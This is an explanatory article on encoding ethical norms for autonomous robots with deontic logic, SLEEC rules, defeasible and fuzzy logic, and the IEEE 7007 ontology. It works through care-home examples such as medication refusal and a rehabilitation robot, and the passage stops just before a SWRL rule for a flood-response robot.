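# Rule-based and ontology-backed ethical decision-making in autonomous robots and systems

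## What does it mean to give a robot ethical rules and an ontology?

Rule-based ethical decision-making uses explicit rules about right and wrong to help determine what an autonomous robot does. People write the rules, engineers translate them into a form software can process, and a program checks the robot's options against them. Some of these robots also have an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things the rules mention, such as rooms, people and medicines. Researchers have proposed this approach for machines including care robots and self-driving cars.

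A norm is a statement that some conduct is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. A rule is a norm in machine-readable form, with the conditions under which it applies. For example, "Don't film people in private" is a norm. Turning it into a rule requires defining what counts as filming and which places are private, which is much of the difficulty.

A familiar example of ethical rules for robots is the three laws in Isaac Asimov's science fiction: do not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm; obey human orders, unless that breaks the first law; protect yourself, unless that breaks either of the others. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), a paper on a service robot in an elderly care home, calls the laws a "compelling, albeit impractical" starting point. They don't settle, for example, whether a skipped tablet counts as harm. The field that studies such problems is called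 machine ethics, a name that goes back to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, defined its concern as the behaviour of machines toward their users, and perhaps toward other machines, and argued that machines need to represent ethical principles explicitly. Their argument draws on a distinction made by the philosopher James Moor. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designer built it that way, like a care robot that has no rule against filming people in the bath but can't do so because it has no camera. An explicit ethical agent holds principles as data and uses them to work out what to do.

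### A resident refuses her medicine

Take a care robot that brings a resident her medicine. She refuses it, and she asks the robot not to tell the nurse.

Garratt, Tolton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 care workers, residents and relatives in Australia for *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*, and the workers described refusals as a daily challenge. This is difficult because residents who are competent to decide have a right to refuse without giving a reason, while workers have a duty to protect them from harm. In earlier studies that Garratt and colleagues review, between 52% and 99% of recorded refusals had no note of how or why they had happened.

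Care homes in England already have a written norm for the situation. In 2014 NICE, which issues guidance on health and social care there, recommended that staff record the circumstances of a refusal, and the resident's reason if she offers one, unless the home already has an agreed plan for such refusals. The "unless" part is an exception clause, which replaces a rule's usual response in stated circumstances. If the resident agrees, staff should also tell the prescriber about any ongoing refusal. Staff therefore need her agreement to tell the prescriber but not to write in her care record, which a nurse may well read. Because NICE wrote its guidance for people, a robot's designer would still have to decide whether making an entry in the record counts as telling the nurse.

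Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated a similar case, which they call the "Medication Dilemma". The resident acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker, only log it, or remind her again. Its software contains two rules: do not disobey the user's instructions, and report to the care worker if the resident acknowledged the reminder without taking the medicine. The rules conflict if she asks the robot to keep quiet about it.

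### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Its most useful elementary result is that a designer needs only one of these three concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), revised in November 2026, starts with obligation, as most writers do. Let $p$ stand for "the robot tells the nurse", $Op$ for "it is obligatory that $p$", and $\neg$ for "not".

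| Status of telling the nurse | Defined through obligation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | $Op$ | The robot must tell her |
| Forbidden | $O\neg p$ | The robot must keep silent |
| Permitted | $\neg O\neg p$ | The robot has no duty to keep silent |
| Optional | $\neg Op \wedge \neg O\neg p$ | The robot has no duty either way |

One could equally start with permission or prohibition and use it to define obligation. The robot must tell the nurse if and only if it is not permitted to keep silent, which is the same as saying that silence is forbidden.

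The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. In everyday speech, "you may tell the nurse" usually means that telling her is optional. In the logic, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so permission to tell the nurse does not imply permission to stay quiet. A programmer who reads "permitted" as "optional" could build a robot that skips its duties.

Obligation resembles necessity in these definitions, except that whatever is necessary is true, while a robot can break an obligation that still holds. The software therefore cannot simply store a norm as a fact about the world. It has to keep what ought to happen separate from what does happen, or it could not detect violations.

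The traditional scheme also assumes that each act is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. This implies that obligations never conflict, or $\neg(Op \wedge O\neg p)$, which standard deontic logic, the best-studied system, takes as an axiom. The medicine robot's rules can violate this axiom. If the resident asks the robot not to report, the reporting rule yields $Op$ and the obedience rule yields $O\neg p$. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot could derive any duty, including a duty to film the bathroom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the axiom as contestable, and anyone building a robot with more than one source of rules has a practical reason to contest it.

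### What the ontology contributes

*Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) uses a common definition of an ontology as a formal and explicit specification of a shared conceptualization. This means that a group of people agree on what kinds of things exist in their domain and write the agreement down so that a machine can process it.

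The kinds, such as Resident, Nurse, Medicine and Bathroom, are called classes. An instance is a particular member of a class, such as this resident or the bathroom next to room 14. Relations connect things, as when a medicine is *prescribed to* a resident or a room is *next to* another. Axioms are statements that constrain classes and relations, for example that every nurse is a member of staff, or that nothing is both a person and a room. A reasoner is software that derives what follows from the ontology, the rules and the known facts.

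Many ontologies use OWL, the Web Ontology Language. OWL is based on description logic, a family of logics designed with limited expressive power so that a program can always finish answering a query. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (Aguado, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) lists FaCT++, Pellet and HermiT among the reasoners for OWL.

A single inference shows how rules and ontology share the work:

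1. A rule forbids filming in private rooms.
2. An axiom in the ontology makes every bathroom a private room.
3. The robot's map records the room next to room 14 as a bathroom.
4. The reasoner concludes that this room is private, and so that filming in it is forbidden.

The ethical judgment is in the rule, which forbids filming in private rooms, while the ontology defines which rooms are private. If the home later opens a treatment room, an engineer can add one axiom classifying it as private, and this rule and any others about private rooms will then apply to it. But if nobody enters the axiom that bathrooms are private, the robot will film in them even though the rule is correctly worded, and an auditor who reads only the rules won't find the error.

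The medicine example needs an ontology too, because the rule against telling the nurse does not specify which classes of action count as telling her, such as leaving a note in the care record. An ontology can also represent the reasons for an action. Houghtaling and colleagues describe IEEE 7007, a 2021 industry standard that provides a vocabulary for robot ethics, including a category for the rationale for an action. In their example, a home-care agent accepts an elder's refusal of medicine on grounds of autonomy. The standard supplies terms that others can use to write such a norm, but does not itself require the agent to accept the refusal.

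A reasoner also needs a convention for missing facts. OWL follows the open-world assumption, under which a fact that nobody has stated is unknown, not false. Prolog, a logic programming language that roboticists also use, follows the closed-world assumption and treats whatever it cannot establish as false. Suppose a rule forbids the robot to tell the prescriber about a refusal if the resident has not agreed, and the robot's files contain nothing about her agreement. A Prolog program concludes that she has not agreed and applies the prohibition. An OWL reasoner cannot determine whether she has agreed, so it cannot derive the prohibition from the rule.

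The closed-world reading seems cautious here only because of how the rule is worded. If the rule were "tell the prescriber if the resident has not objected", the same empty file would lead the Prolog robot to tell the prescriber. Human guidance often handles such gaps by stating a default. NICE, for example, tells prescribers to assume that residents have the capacity to make decisions. Someone has to write defaults for a robot too. Permission needs one because it is the absence of a contrary duty, and under the open-world assumption, failing to find such a duty does not prove that none exists.

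### Written rules and learned behaviour

All of this assumes that somebody writes the norms down. The alternative is to let behaviour emerge from data, such as records of what care workers did or which actions people approved. Ramanayake and Nallur call the first approach top-down and the second bottom-up.

With written rules, a person can read the rule that blocked an action and dispute it. But Ramanayake and Nallur argue that it may be impossible to write rules in advance for every situation in an elder-care home, and they cite an estimate that fitting one kind of self-driving car to local ethics would take nearly 200 rules, ordered in several ways. A system that learns its behaviour adapts to local custom more easily, but it contains no definition of ethical conduct, so nobody can guarantee that what it has learned is ethical. It is also hard to inspect. Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics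 of Artificial Intelligence* that when a neural network extracts patterns from data, even the programmer does not really know which patterns it has used.

Some systems sit in between, combining stated rules with human judgments about particular cases. Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, had a computer derive a principle from ethicists' judgments about particular dilemmas, then programmed it into Nao, a toddler-sized robot. According to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*, Nao uses the principle to balance the benefit of the medicine, the harm of missing it and the patient's autonomy when deciding how often to remind a patient and when to notify an overseer such as a doctor. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot keeps its two written rules and adds a library of cases on which an experienced elder-care practitioner gave an opinion. The robot may bend a rule when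 similar cases support doing so and the settings that make up its "character" allow it.

### Norms as constraints, values as objectives

The resident's health and her independence are not norms. They are values, and an action can serve them more or less well. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, build their account of machine governance on this difference. Conduct either complies with a norm or violates it, so they model norms as constraints to satisfy. Conduct promotes a value to some degree, so they model values as quantities to promote. Their formula for choosing an action combines the two:

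$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; v(s,a) \quad \text{subject to } (s,a) \in AR$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $A$ is the set of actions, and $v(s,a)$ measures how well action $a$ promotes the value in that situation. The acceptable region, $AR$, contains the pairs of situation and action that the norms allow. The robot discards every action outside this region, then chooses the remaining action with the highest $v(s,a)$, written $a^*(s)$.

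Suppose the medicine robot could restrain the resident and give her the tablet, tell the nurse at once, remind the resident later, or log the refusal and leave, but its norms forbid using force or telling the nurse against the resident's wishes. Only the last two actions remain. In Ramanayake and Nallur's scoring, a follow-up reminder adds a fixed amount to wellbeing but reduces autonomy more with each repetition, while logging the refusal scores positively on autonomy. On a first refusal, the robot would therefore remind her later if it maximises wellbeing, or log the refusal and leave if it maximises autonomy. Telling the nurse might do more for her health than either, but the robot never scores that option because its norms have already ruled it out.

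Hard constraints are both attractive and risky because no expected benefit, however large, allows the robot to break a prohibition. This is reassuring when the prohibition is a good one. Sileno and Zurek acknowledge that the acceptable region may exclude high-value behaviour, and conclude that people have to keep reassessing the norms.

The boundary of the region also depends on a default. A permissive default accepts any action the norms don't forbid, while a restrictive default accepts only actions they explicitly permit or require. If the robot's planner proposes phoning the resident's daughter, an action no rule mentions, the robot may call her only under the permissive default. Under that default, the designer has to restate obligations as prohibitions, because an obligation does not by itself forbid the alternatives. For example, a duty to record the refusal becomes a prohibition on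 leaving it unrecorded, which the definitions in the table above allow.

Without constraints, the formula describes an agent that considers only value. If every action has the same value, any acceptable action will do. If the norms leave no acceptable action, they are in conflict, and the formula cannot be used to choose one. Sileno and Zurek offer this as a sketch and report no robot that runs on it. It is still a convenient way to ask which of a system's ethical commitments are fixed limits and which can be traded off.

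A robot that considers several values needs a way to combine them into one number, commonly a weighted sum, and someone has to choose the weights. Surveys of what people want give only partial guidance. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), all the groups consulted put a resident's autonomy above care when she declines a therapy session, but put safety first in a case where staff might not be able to find the resident afterwards. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, asked 524 people to judge a human or robot carer facing a patient who refuses medicine. Participants found it more acceptable to respect the refusal, but rated the carer who did so as less competent and less trustworthy. A designer taking weights from this survey would first have to decide which of its questions to use.

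## How is an ethical principle turned into a rule a machine can apply?

Before a robot can apply a value such as autonomy, someone has to turn that value into specific instructions, such as what to do when a half-dressed man asks the robot to open the curtains. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a five-stage method for doing this, which several later groups have adopted. The method produces SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they draw on. The paper's running example is a robot that helps a person get dressed at home. It has cameras, a voice, a touch screen, control of the curtains and a line to a remote support team.

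### From a principle to a first rule

The method starts with stakeholders deciding which principles matter for this robot in this setting. They may include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists, developers and members of the public. Townsend and colleagues suggest starting from the seven duties that the philosopher W. D. Ross listed, such as keeping faith, making amends and avoiding harm, then adding principles from law, professional codes and cultural or religious texts. Townsend and colleagues deliberately leave the list unranked. For the dressing robot, the list includes doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and privacy.

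Next, the roboticists explain what the robot can do, since a rule about emotions is useless for a machine that can't detect them. The stakeholders go through these capabilities and ask which principles each one affects. Principles are too abstract to match with hardware directly, so the group picks stand-ins, such as the user's consent for autonomy. In the example, healthcare professionals link the robot's voice to psychological health, since a voice can reassure. Design choices also matter, because an infrared motion sensor raises fewer privacy worries than one that uses a camera.

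When one of the robot's capabilities is relevant to an ethical principle, the group can write a default rule. For example, voice recognition lets the user give instructions, which serves his autonomy, so the robot opens the curtains when he asks.

Stakeholders and domain experts then look for problems. For example, open curtains threaten the user's privacy if he is undressed. Some problems are legal, as when a robot that reads emotions may have to tell the user that it does so. When two principles conflict, the stakeholders judge which matters more in this setting and add an exception clause to the rule. In the curtain example, they put privacy first, so if the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains shut and explains why.

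Finally, they label the longer rule, note which principles it helps and harms, and check it again. Being refused might badly upset the user, so they add a second exception that has the robot open the curtains if he is highly distressed. They stop when another round would not make them more confident in the rule.

Deciding when to stop adding exceptions is also a judgment. Townsend and colleagues mention one more they could have written, for a user who is undressed at night with the lights off. Other exceptions are easy to imagine. For example, a robot that dresses people could offer a distressed user a robe before exposing him to the street.

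### Rules that change the robot

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, build this method into a longer process for AI agents in general, including chatbots. Developers first specify what the agent can do. Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, regulators, developers and users then draw up the rules, and software checks them for defects, including clashes between rules. Engineers build the agent with the rules as guardrails and verify that it complies. If a stage fails, people go back to an earlier one or cancel the project.

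Their example is a home-help robot whose tasks the designers chose with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor, but forbids the call if the person does not assent. An unconscious person can't assent, so this exception, which seems to respect autonomy, would stop the robot from calling for help.

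An automated check exposes this defect. The repaired autonomy rule applies the ban only to someone who is responsive, so the engineers must give the robot a way to find out, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response. If they can't build this, or if the stakeholders can't agree on the rule, Calinescu and colleagues think the project should stop, and they regard that as a good outcome. Engineering processes rarely treat stopping this way, and commercial developers may be less keen on it.

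### What "unless" means

A SLEEC rule has this form, with as many exception clauses as the writers need:

> when $C_0$ then $O_0$, unless $C_1$ in which case $O_1$

Each $C$ is a condition, usually something the robot can sense, and each $O$ is an obligation to act. A second exception adds a condition $C_2$ with its own response $O_2$, and so on. The form reads like ordinary English, so lawyers and carers can write rules in it, but a program needs each rule to have one exact meaning. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) provides that meaning by translating the rules into classical logic.

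They begin with the word "unless". "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she attends if she is not in Rome. It also seems to imply that she stays away if she is in Rome, but the speaker could add without contradiction that she may join remotely from there. So "$O_0$ unless $C_1$" means only $\neg C_1 \rightarrow O_0$. Adding "in which case $O_1$" gives the other half, $C_1 \rightarrow O_1$.

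With two exceptions, Troquard and colleagues treat the second as an exception to the first. The rule then becomes three statements:

$$C_0 \wedge \neg C_1 \rightarrow O_0$$
$$C_0 \wedge C_1 \wedge \neg C_2 \rightarrow O_1$$
$$C_0 \wedge C_1 \wedge C_2 \rightarrow O_2$$

In the curtain example, $C_0$ is the user's request to open the curtains, $C_1$ is that the user is undressed and $C_2$ is that he is highly distressed. If he asks while dressed, the first statement applies and the robot must open them. If he is undressed and calm, it must keep them shut and say why. If he is undressed and highly distressed, it must open them.

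Before translating the rules, an engineer has to clear up ambiguities in their wording. In the original, the user "tells" the robot to open the curtains and the robot "tells" the user why it won't, so "tell" means both ask and inform. Once the rules are translated, off-the-shelf software can work out the obligations. Deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true, though this matters less for a robot with only a few rules.

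The choice of software can also settle cases that the rule's writers never discussed. The Prolog version uses the closed-world assumption, so it treats the user as undressed whenever it has no record that he is dressed, and as not highly distressed whenever it has no record that he is. If both sensors fail, the curtains stay shut, however upset he is.

### Rule S2 and the patient in pain

A longer rule shows how much depends on the nesting. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetes patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. Rule S2 applies during training:

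- When the patient is not exercising ($C_0$), show her the next exercise after one minute ($O_0$).
- Unless she did fewer repetitions than expected ($C_1$), in which case encourage her ($O_1$).
- Unless the robot has already encouraged her ($C_2$), in which case ask for her input on the screen ($O_2$).
- Unless the exercises have given her physical problems ($C_3$), in which case tell her the session is suspended and alert the nurse ($O_3$).

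Each clause trades one principle against another. Encouraging the patient is meant to benefit her health. Asking for her input gives up some of that benefit to respect her autonomy and dignity, and suspending the session gives up some of it to avoid harm.

The table applies the semantics of Troquard and colleagues, which the robot's software also follows, to a patient who has stopped exercising.

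| Too few repetitions ($C_1$) | Already encouraged ($C_2$) | Physical problem ($C_3$) | The robot must |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Show the next exercise after a minute |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage her |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask for her input |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage her |
| No | No | Yes | Show the next exercise after a minute |

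The last row is alarming because the patient has hurt herself finishing her repetitions, yet the robot gives her a minute's rest and then another exercise. $C_0$ is true and $C_1$ is false, so the rule yields $O_0$. Every later obligation requires $C_1$ to be true, so the robot never checks whether she is hurt.

De Sanctis and colleagues have the robot encourage the patient first so that it can tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem and avoid stopping sessions needlessly. They add that the robot's ordinary mission software should handle severe problems, outside the SLEEC rules. This is a reasonable defence of the fifth row, at least for mild complaints, but it doesn't fit the sixth, where the patient did everything the robot asked and her motivation doesn't need testing. The robot's enforcement software returned the expected obligations in tests, but the expected answers came from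 the same semantics, so the tests could not show that an answer was bad.

If the brackets were placed differently, the robot would call the nurse. Troquard and colleagues nest each exception inside the one before it, but mention in a footnote that the rule could instead be grouped from the left. Each exception then qualifies everything before it, so the last exception whose condition is true applies, regardless of the earlier ones. The rule language in Calinescu and colleagues appears to work this way, since its agents follow the "outermost" exception that applies. Two robots could therefore load the same sentence and treat the injured patient differently. The difference doesn't show up in the curtain rule, because a user who is dressed and highly distressed gets open curtains under either grouping.

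The left-hand grouping would also, oddly, give a patient a question on the screen instead of her next exercise if the robot had encouraged her earlier and she then finished her repetitions. It would be safer not to rely on the brackets, but to limit S2 to patients without physical problems and write a separate rule for physical problems, which would call the nurse on either reading.

### Duties that arise from broken duties

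Exceptions cover cases in which the default duty should not apply. Another kind of rule covers cases in which the duty applies but the robot fails to fulfil it. In the instruction "give the medicine; if you don't give it, tell the nurse", philosophers call the second half a contrary-to-duty obligation because it arises only when someone has broken another duty.

Robots need many rules for what to do when a duty hasn't been met, since they drop things, arrive late and run out of battery. Standard deontic logic handles these rules badly. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) attributes this to the logic's definition of obligation, under which something is obligatory if and only if it is true in every ideal world, where everything is as it should be. In every ideal world, the resident has had her medicine. If she hasn't, the world is less than ideal whether or not the robot tells the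 nurse. The definition only separates ideal worlds from the rest, so it can't express that one flawed world is better than another.

The failure also appears in the formulas. Let $m$ stand for "the robot gives the medicine" and $t$ for "the robot tells the nurse". Writing the second half of the instruction as $O(\neg m \rightarrow t)$ adds nothing, because $Om$ already implies $O(\neg m \rightarrow x)$ for any $x$, including "the robot films the bathroom". The formula also doesn't let the robot conclude $Ot$ after missing a dose.

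The alternative is $\neg m \rightarrow Ot$, which does give the robot a duty to tell the nurse once it has missed the dose. Now add a sensible companion norm, that the robot should give the medicine without bothering the nurse, written $O(m \rightarrow \neg t)$. Suppose the robot misses the dose:

1. From $Om$ and $O(m \rightarrow \neg t)$ it follows that $O\neg t$.
2. From $\neg m$ and $\neg m \rightarrow Ot$ it follows that $Ot$.
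3. The robot must both tell the nurse and not tell her, which the logic's axiom against conflicting duties rules out.

Writing the companion as $m \rightarrow O\neg t$ removes the contradiction, but this formula follows from $m$ being false, so it too adds nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes a general pattern in which the formal versions either contradict themselves or violate some other plausible condition, such as that the norms be independent of one another. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the puzzle in 1963. In *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, Furbach and Schon (2014) used an automated theorem prover to confirm that the norms in a version about theft and punishment were inconsistent. A designer can use such a check to find the problem before the robot encounters it.

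One remedy is to rank the worlds more finely. In the best world, the resident gets her medicine and nobody disturbs the nurse. A world where she misses it and the nurse knows is worse, and one where she misses it and the nurse doesn't know is worse still. Once she has missed the dose, the robot's duty is to bring about the best world it still can, so it tells the nurse.

### What defeasible rules do instead

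Another remedy is to use defeasible rules, whose conclusions can be withdrawn when an exception or a stronger rule applies. In classical logic, adding facts never removes a conclusion. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) defines a defeasible theory as a triple $(F, R, >)$, where $F$ is a set of facts, $R$ a set of rules, and $>$ a relation that specifies which of two conflicting rules is stronger.

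The medicine robot might have two rules, with $\Rightarrow$ marking a defeasible obligation:

- $r_1$: a dose is due $\Rightarrow$ give the medicine
- $r_2$: the resident refuses $\Rightarrow$ do not give the medicine
- $r_2 > r_1$

If the only fact is that a dose is due, the robot must give it. If the resident also refuses it, a stronger rule overrides that duty. The robot never draws both conclusions, so no contradiction arises.

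The logic handles broken duties by allowing a chain of duties on the right-hand side of a rule, joined by the symbol $\otimes$. For example, $r_1$ could become "a dose is due $\Rightarrow$ give the medicine $\otimes$ tell the nurse". The robot must give the medicine, and if it violates that duty, it must tell the nurse. If the robot forgets the dose, it has violated the first duty, so the second takes effect. But if the resident refuses the medicine, $r_2$ defeats the first duty, so the robot has violated nothing and this rule does not require it to tell the nurse. A home that wants staff to hear about refusals would need a separate rule.

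So a tablet can be left on the tray because a duty was defeated or because it was broken, and the two cases can call for different conduct. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) illustrates this with a ban on fences that has an exception for cliffs. Someone who puts up a fence where there is no cliff owes a penalty, because the ban is still in force and he has violated it.

Systems can easily lose this distinction, because many defeasible systems let the more specific rule override the more general one. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) discusses an old example: do not kill, but if you kill, do it gently. The second norm is more specific, so a system that always favors specificity would let it override the first and treat someone who kills gently as having done nothing wrong. For the medicine robot, the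 same mistake would turn "give the medicine; if you don't, tell the nurse" into a free choice between the two. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) avoids this mistake in another way, by requiring the duties it derives to be consistent with the facts. In its example, a manager who does not review a budget ought not to submit it, but her duty to review it still holds when her failure is not assumed.

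People who write SLEEC rules can make the same mistake, even in a rule that reads naturally. Under the semantics of Troquard and colleagues, "When a dose is due then give the medicine, unless the robot has not given it, in which case tell the nurse" imposes the duty to give the medicine only when the robot does give it, so the robot can never break that duty. "Otherwise" is a better word than "unless" for handling a failure. In the grammar of De Sanctis and colleagues, an obligation can carry a deadline followed by "otherwise" and a fallback. Their mealtime rule, for instance, has the robot gently wake a sleeping patient within five minutes, otherwise alert the nurse. The medicine rule could take the same form.

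### Words without sharp edges

A robot may have to decide whether a user is "highly distressed" or whether it is standing "too close" to someone, and none of these logics provides a way to do so. The conditions in the rules so far are either true or false, but people apply such words by degrees. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be true to a degree between 0 and 1. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) use it to assign numbers to the vague words in SLEEC rules.

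Suppose a care home decides that half a metre or less is definitely too close, that a metre and a half or more definitely isn't, and that the truth of "too close" falls steadily in between. For a distance $d$ between those limits, the degree is

$$\mu(d) = \frac{1.5 - d}{1.5 - 0.5}$$

At 0.8 metres, the robot counts as "too close" to a degree of 0.7. If the home has set a threshold of 0.6 for the rule "when too close then back away", the robot backs away. At one metre the degree is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the robot stays where it is.

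In this example, the degree reaches 0.6 at exactly 0.9 metres, so the robot would behave the same way if the home had written "closer than 0.9 metres". When a rule uses one measurement and a fixed threshold, fuzzy logic adds only a record of how the cutoff was chosen.

It is more useful when several measurements bear on one word. To decide whether the user is highly distressed, Assadi and Inverardi combine age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each is low, medium or high (or young, middle-aged or old) to some degree. A table assigns a distress level $D_i$ of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 to each combination, and the combination's weight $w_i$ is the degree of its worst-fitting part. The overall score is the weighted average:

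$$D^* = \frac{\sum_i D_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In their worked case, the score of 0.635 exceeds their threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user. They also propose this method for resolving dilemmas.

The calculation works only if the measurements are well chosen. Body temperature and heart rate both rise with a fever, so a user with flu might score as highly distressed and find the curtains open. Somebody also has to pick the threshold and fill in the table, which has 81 combinations for four measurements at three levels each. Assadi and Inverardi let the user set some of these numbers, such as how much each garment counts towards being dressed. In one of their examples, a sock and a hat together score 0.23, below the threshold of 0.8, so the robot classifies the wearer as undressed.

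### Who does the moral work?

A sceptic could object that the machine only looks up the answer, because people have already done everything difficult. They picked the principles, decided that privacy takes priority over autonomy at the window, and set the threshold for distress.

Townsend and colleagues agree that people write the rules and say they don't see this as a drawback. Families will want assurance about a machine's principles before they leave an elderly parent with it. Delegating a moral dispute to a machine also wouldn't settle it, since the people who disagreed about the curtains would start disagreeing about the machine's authority. This is a good reply to anyone who expected the robot to be a moral thinker, because a care home mostly needs it to apply a defensible rule.

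But if the ethical judgment lies in the rules, it matters a great deal who writes them. Townsend and colleagues want users, carers and community leaders involved. De Sanctis and colleagues drafted the rehabilitation rules themselves and refined them with four experts, all researchers in areas related to computer science who had published on SLEEC methods. The experts improved the rules, for example by having the robot ask permission to leave the door open when a private room gets too warm. They disagreed about why a patient's consent is needed before sharing her data. One saw it as a legal requirement, while two others saw it as a matter of her autonomy. A patient or a physiotherapist might have asked what happens to someone who finishes the set and is in pain.

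The objection also wrongly assumes that people can do all the moral reasoning beforehand. Townsend and colleagues accept that a principle can always need further exceptions, and Calinescu and colleagues list the question of when a set of rules is sufficient among the open problems. A human carer can notice that something is wrong when her instructions don't cover a case, but a robot that has only the rule will carry out the default as readily in a case its designers never imagined as in those they discussed.

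## What does an ontology add to the rules?

The designers of the rehabilitation robot knew what they meant by "physical problems" and "the nurse", but a second manufacturer or a safety inspector might read those words differently, and the robot doesn't understand them. A shared ontology gives the people and the robot the same definitions.

IEEE 7007, the standard with a category for the reasons behind an action, attempts to do this for robot ethics in general. Houghtaling and colleagues, who helped write it, call it the first industry standard of its kind. IEEE, the engineering association that published it, offers it as a guide for developers and a common reference for engineers and ethicists, and does not tie it to a particular application (IEEE, 2021).

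### The parts of IEEE 7007

The standard is the middle of three levels of ontology. Foundational ontologies, at the level above, define very general terms such as "object" and "process". At the level below, developers write ontologies for particular applications by adding their own subclasses. The standard contains no instances, so it defines a class for agents but does not describe any particular robot.

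A small top-level ontology supplies the general terms for the rest of the standard. It separates physical entities, which exist in space and time, from abstract ones such as plans. Physical entities include agents, documents and situations. A situation is a part of reality that an agent can perceive, made up of things and the relations between them, such as a resident sitting in bed with a full pill cup beside her. Prestes, Houghtaling and colleagues (2021), in *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems*, warn against using it as a top-level ontology for other purposes because it contains only what the standard requires.

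The rest of the standard consists of four ontologies, each for one subdomain.

| Subdomain | Some of its classes | A question it helps software answer |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and ethical principles | Norm, ethical theory, agent plan | Which norms must this plan satisfy? |
| Data privacy and protection | Personal data, controller, access policy | Which policy governed the use of this file? |
| Transparency and accountability | Explanation, audience, transparency concern | Which data went into this explanation? |
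| Ethical violation management | Norm violation, ethical behaviour monitor, responsibility ascription | Who is responsible for this violation? |

In the privacy ontology, any information artifact about a person is personal data, and health data is one kind of personal data. So once an engineer classifies the robot's log of refused medicines as health data, a care home's rule about who may open personal data also covers the log.

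The transparency ontology covers what happens when somebody asks the robot for an explanation. In an example from Houghtaling and colleagues, a head nurse asks why a patient's medicine arrived late. She is the audience, and the delay is her transparency concern. The robot selects an explanation plan, which determines what to explain and how. It might report that another nurse cancelled the order, or that the medicine was out of stock. It can also attach the provenance of this information, such as the inventory file or the nurse's log, so that she can check it.

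### How a norm reaches an action

The ontology of norms links five of the standard's main ideas in a chain. An agent perceives its surroundings as a situation, selects a plan that suits the situation from its plan repertoire, and carries out the plan's actions. Those actions should satisfy norms that come from an ethical theory to which the agent "subscribes". The theory also constrains which plans the agent may select.

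When a resident refuses her pill, the refusal is the situation, and the robot's repertoire might contain plans to remind her later, log the refusal and tell the nurse. If the robot follows a theory of medical duty, its designers restrict it to the plans that theory prescribes.

This ontology puts norms and actions in different branches, so the software can distinguish what ought to happen from what does happen. It needs this distinction to detect violations.

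Norms can also depend on roles and settings. An agent in the role of caregiver becomes responsible for representing and protecting the person who depends on it, and a family may expect different conduct than a business does. The ontology also has a class for ethical dilemmas, which covers conflicts between norms and cases where no choice is clearly acceptable. A robot can use this class to record that it faces a dilemma, but the class provides no method for resolving it.

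The vocabulary is broad enough to describe machines that do no ethical reasoning. Houghtaling and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that stops whenever it detects movement nearby. They count it as selecting plans under a kind of duty-based ethics, because its programmers built the constraint into its code. In Moor's terms, it is an implicit ethical agent. A manufacturer could therefore describe almost any machine with a safety cutout in the standard's terms, so such a description is not evidence that the machine can reason about ethics.

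### A robot in a flood

Houghtaling and colleagues work through one application in detail. A robot assists human teams responding to floods by recommending plans to them, such as where to send help and where to evacuate residents. Two norms constrain its recommendations:

- It is obligatory to deploy emergency services to an area at high risk of flooding.
- It is forbidden to evacuate people into an unsafe area.

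To describe this robot, they extend the standard with two kinds of agent, three kinds of agent plan and two further classes based on the top-level ontology. They then create instances, including an area called "area1" that contains a smaller area, "wobegon", which has the property "high risk".

They write the two norms in SWRL, which adds if-then rules to OWL. Zhai, Martínez Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *A Rule-Based Reasoner for Underwater Robots Using OWL and SWRL*, give a simple example of such a rule: if a person $x$ has age $y$, and $y$ is greater than 65, then $x$ is elderly. The current version of OWL can define that class without SWRL. But OWL's class definitions can't express a rule that forbids a delivery if the tablet contains something the recipient is allergic to. Such a rule must require that the ingredient in the tablet is the same one that appears in her allergy record,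 and SWRL can do this because its rules have variables.

With simplified names, the rule for the prohibition in the flood is:

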